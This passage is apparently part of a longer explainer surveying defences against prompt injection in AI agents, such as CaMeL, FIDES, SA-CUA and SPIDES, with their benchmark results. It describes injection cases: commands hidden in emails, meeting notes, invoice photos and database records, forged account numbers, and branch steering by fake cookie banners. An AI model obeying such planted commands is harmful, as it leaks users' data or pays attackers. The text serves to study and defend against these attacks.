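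If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. A command in the email might spoil the summary, but the privileged model, which has the tools, never receives it. The controller can return the quarantined model's actual answer, rather than a name, if it first checks that the answer is on a fixed list of answers, such as "invoice" or "receipt".

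Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a command in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

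### Tracking where each value came from

DeepMind responded with CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds provenance tracking, a record of where each value came from. The planner sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system, describes how the records work. Each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their records. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their records, then allows or denies the call. In Bob's case, the address came from the meeting notes, so a policy can stop the email or ask the user to approve it.

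FIDES, a Microsoft system, chooses its actions one at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out, every piece of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Combining two pieces of data gives the stricter label of each kind:

trusted + untrusted → untrusted
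readers {A, B, C} + readers {B, C, D} → readers {B, C}

The planner's conversation also has a label, which starts as trusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. The planner can open the variable to read the contents, but from then on the conversation is untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

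As a middle course, the planner can ask a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the answer to, for example, yes or no. A policy may allow actions based on that answer, since one word can hardly contain a command. But the answer can still be wrong and lead the agent to take the wrong action.

### Paying a photographed invoice

Suppose a user types "Pay the plumber's invoice" and attaches a photograph of it. The invoice shows an account number and an amount of £480. Someone has also printed a line at the bottom telling AI assistants to email the customer's bank statements to an outside address.

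In a system built like CaMeL, the planner receives the typed sentence and the name of the file, but not the picture. It might write this program, simplified here:

```
photo = open_file("invoice.jpg")
account, amount = ask_quarantined_model(photo, "account number and amount due")
send_money(account, amount)
```

The quarantined model has to be a VLM because it reads the photograph. Even if it follows the printed command, it can't send an email, because it has no tools and the interpreter accepts only an account number and an amount from it. The program still has three lines, and none sends an email. The result would be the same if the attacker had hidden the command in altered pixels, or if the VLM had no training against prompt injection.

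Now suppose that a fraudster has replaced the account number without printing a command. The quarantined model reads the number correctly, and the program pays the fraudster. The defence would also fail if altered pixels made the model read £480 as £4,800, since in both cases the program follows the user's plan with false data.

The interpreter can at least tell that both values came from the photograph. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy that would apply here:

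allow send_money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source

This stops the fraud, but it also stops payment of every genuine invoice, because the right account number comes from the photograph just as a wrong one would. The policy could ask the user to approve the payment instead. But few people know their plumber's account number well enough to spot a wrong one, and Willison worries that users who have to approve every action will start approving whatever they are asked to.

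It would be better to check the number against something the forger can't reach, such as the user's own record of earlier payments to the plumber. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, call this endorsement and require the software to work out the expected value without consulting the suspect document, and only then compare it with the value in the document. A forger can make the check fail but can't get a chosen number through it. This avoids the refund assistant's problem of having to decide between true and false claims that looked identical. The user has no such record for a new supplier, so they would have to confirm the number some other way. The amount needs its own check, perhaps against the plumber's quote.

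In AgentDojo's text-file version of this task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file gives the payee and the amount. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, point out that people typically use agents this way, leaving the details to a document. A policy that works only when the user states every detail would therefore interfere with much ordinary use.

### The cost in completed tasks

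Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. The variables alone did not stop every injection, because the planner could still open one and follow the instructions inside.

The zero shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one attack in AgentDojo uses, but someone running a real system has to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

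The protected agent completed far fewer tasks, even with no attack under way:

| Type of task in AgentDojo | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Part of this loss comes from the tasks themselves. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. The rest of the loss comes from planners that handle the variables badly, and a better model can reduce it. With o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

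Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary a lot. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with attacks adapted to each one. They found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

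Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a smaller performance loss with newer models. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planner has to write code for results it will never see, so they first gave it a full description of what each tool returns. The loss seems to be shrinking as planners improve, but 13 points is still a lot.

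Their main finding was that protected agents can still be attacked when they work together, because one agent's data can become another's instructions. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent collected job applications from a database and sent a summary to a second agent, whose job was to pass it to a colleague. Both agents followed their own rules, but the second treated the whole message as its user's request. A command planted in the database therefore reached the second agent's planner, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

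Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by splitting each message between agents into instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving planner can't read. The CCIS message was arranged in much the same way, with reserved fields for the caller's digits. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the split messages. The unprotected rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. However, these were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity.

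### Agents that work from a screen

A tool such as send_money always does the same kind of thing, so a policy can refer to it by name. An agent that operates a screen mostly clicks and types, and a click might pay a bill, close a window or open an advertisement, depending on what the screen shows at that point. The agent also normally looks at the screen after each action to decide on the next, which a planner that isn't allowed to see untrusted content can't do.

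Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, extended CaMeL to screens by having the planner prepare for many possible situations in advance. At each step of the plan, a quarantined VLM describes the screen. A second quarantined call compares the description with a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the branch that matches. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo.

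Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. By that measure, the protected version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 of the 109 tasks that the model had solved without protection. With a single plan, it solved only 31. To get the higher score in practice, someone would have to know which of the five plans to use.

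The results for UI-TARS, a small open model, were closer. It solved 60 of 339 tasks without protection. With protection, it solved 51 with one plan and 77 when success with any of three plans counted. A strong planner evidently makes up for most of what a weak agent loses through isolation.

Attackers can also exploit long plans with many branches. They still can't add a step that the planner didn't write, but a misleading picture can change which branch the interpreter takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to click on it. A banner with altered pixels did the same, even when a second model checked the first one's answer.

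SA-CUA, a system by Seip and colleagues, lets the planner see the screen only after software has covered everything untrusted. It uses the accessibility tree, a description of buttons and text that programs supply for screen readers. It first hides all page content, then uncovers only what its rules identify as the site operator's own. It also blocks clicks in the covered areas. The covering restores some of the information about who wrote what, which a plain screenshot lacks.

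When the agent needs a value from a covered area, a quarantined model reads it and the software tries to endorse it, as with the plumber's account number. Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with their own rerun of Foerster and colleagues' design, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B as planner:

| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for screens | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
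| Commands mixed into the task: attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Commands mixed into the task: tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| False values: attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| False values: tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld tasks, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The false values included email addresses that closely resembled a colleague's, which is the same kind of fraud as the altered account number. CaMeL's zero in that test is little evidence that it can detect them, because in 81.2% of runs it achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. SA-CUA did nearly as well as the unprotected agent where a trusted source could confirm the value. On ordinary tasks it lost almost half of that agent's performance, partly because no trusted source exists for much of what people want from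 the web. Seip and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some requirement. Often only the seller's own information shows whether a laptop meets it.

In 160 hand-labelled screens, the covering let through no untrusted free text, but it also hid between 62% and 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model had written the rules.

One small result in the same paper favours leaving the decision to a good model. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and still completed all ten tasks, while two emails from a lookalike sender succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Ten attacks that nobody had adapted to Opus 5 can't establish a low failure rate. To justify its drawbacks, external control has to offer guarantees against attacks that nobody has tried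 yet.

A browser agent can avoid some of the difficulty by reading a page's underlying text instead of a screenshot. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the ideas of FIDES to such agents. The user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label each element of their pages as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read it. In tests, the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, which is about as strong an attacker as one can simulate. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

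Users had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task, and the experiment assumed an ideal user who never approves an unsafe action. SPIDES also needs website operators to supply the labels and keep them correct. With a scanned invoice, it would only be able to mark the whole picture as untrusted.

Developers can already use FIDES, which became part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026). Like CCIS, such controls protect only the parts of a system that someone has converted. Callers on a converted trunk got faster connections and lost nothing, whereas a protected agent can no longer do some of the tasks it could do before.

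### Requests that need no action

All these systems control what an agent does, so they do little to control what a chatbot tells its user. If a user asks for instructions for making a bomb, there is no payment or email for a policy to block, and the request comes from the system's most trusted source. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default and check only tool calls.

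Moving control outside the model doesn't stop a user's harmful request, even if the request is in a picture. If the user uploads the picture and types "answer the question in this image", the planner can write a proper program that sends the picture to the quarantined model and displays the reply. Only the quarantined model's training can then stop it from answering, and an adversarial perturbation may weaken the effect of that training. Provenance tracking doesn't help an output filter either, because the filter has to judge what the reply means.

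Policies can restrain users when causing harm requires a tool. A shop could block its assistant from paying any refund above £100, and the limit would hold whatever argument or picture a customer sent.

A stranger can still distort an answer. Costa and colleagues mention an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent would send the empty summary as a Slack message, as planned, and no policy on actions would block it. They suggest that a stricter policy could also require the message's content to be trusted, but then the assistant could no longer send anyone a summary of email from outside.
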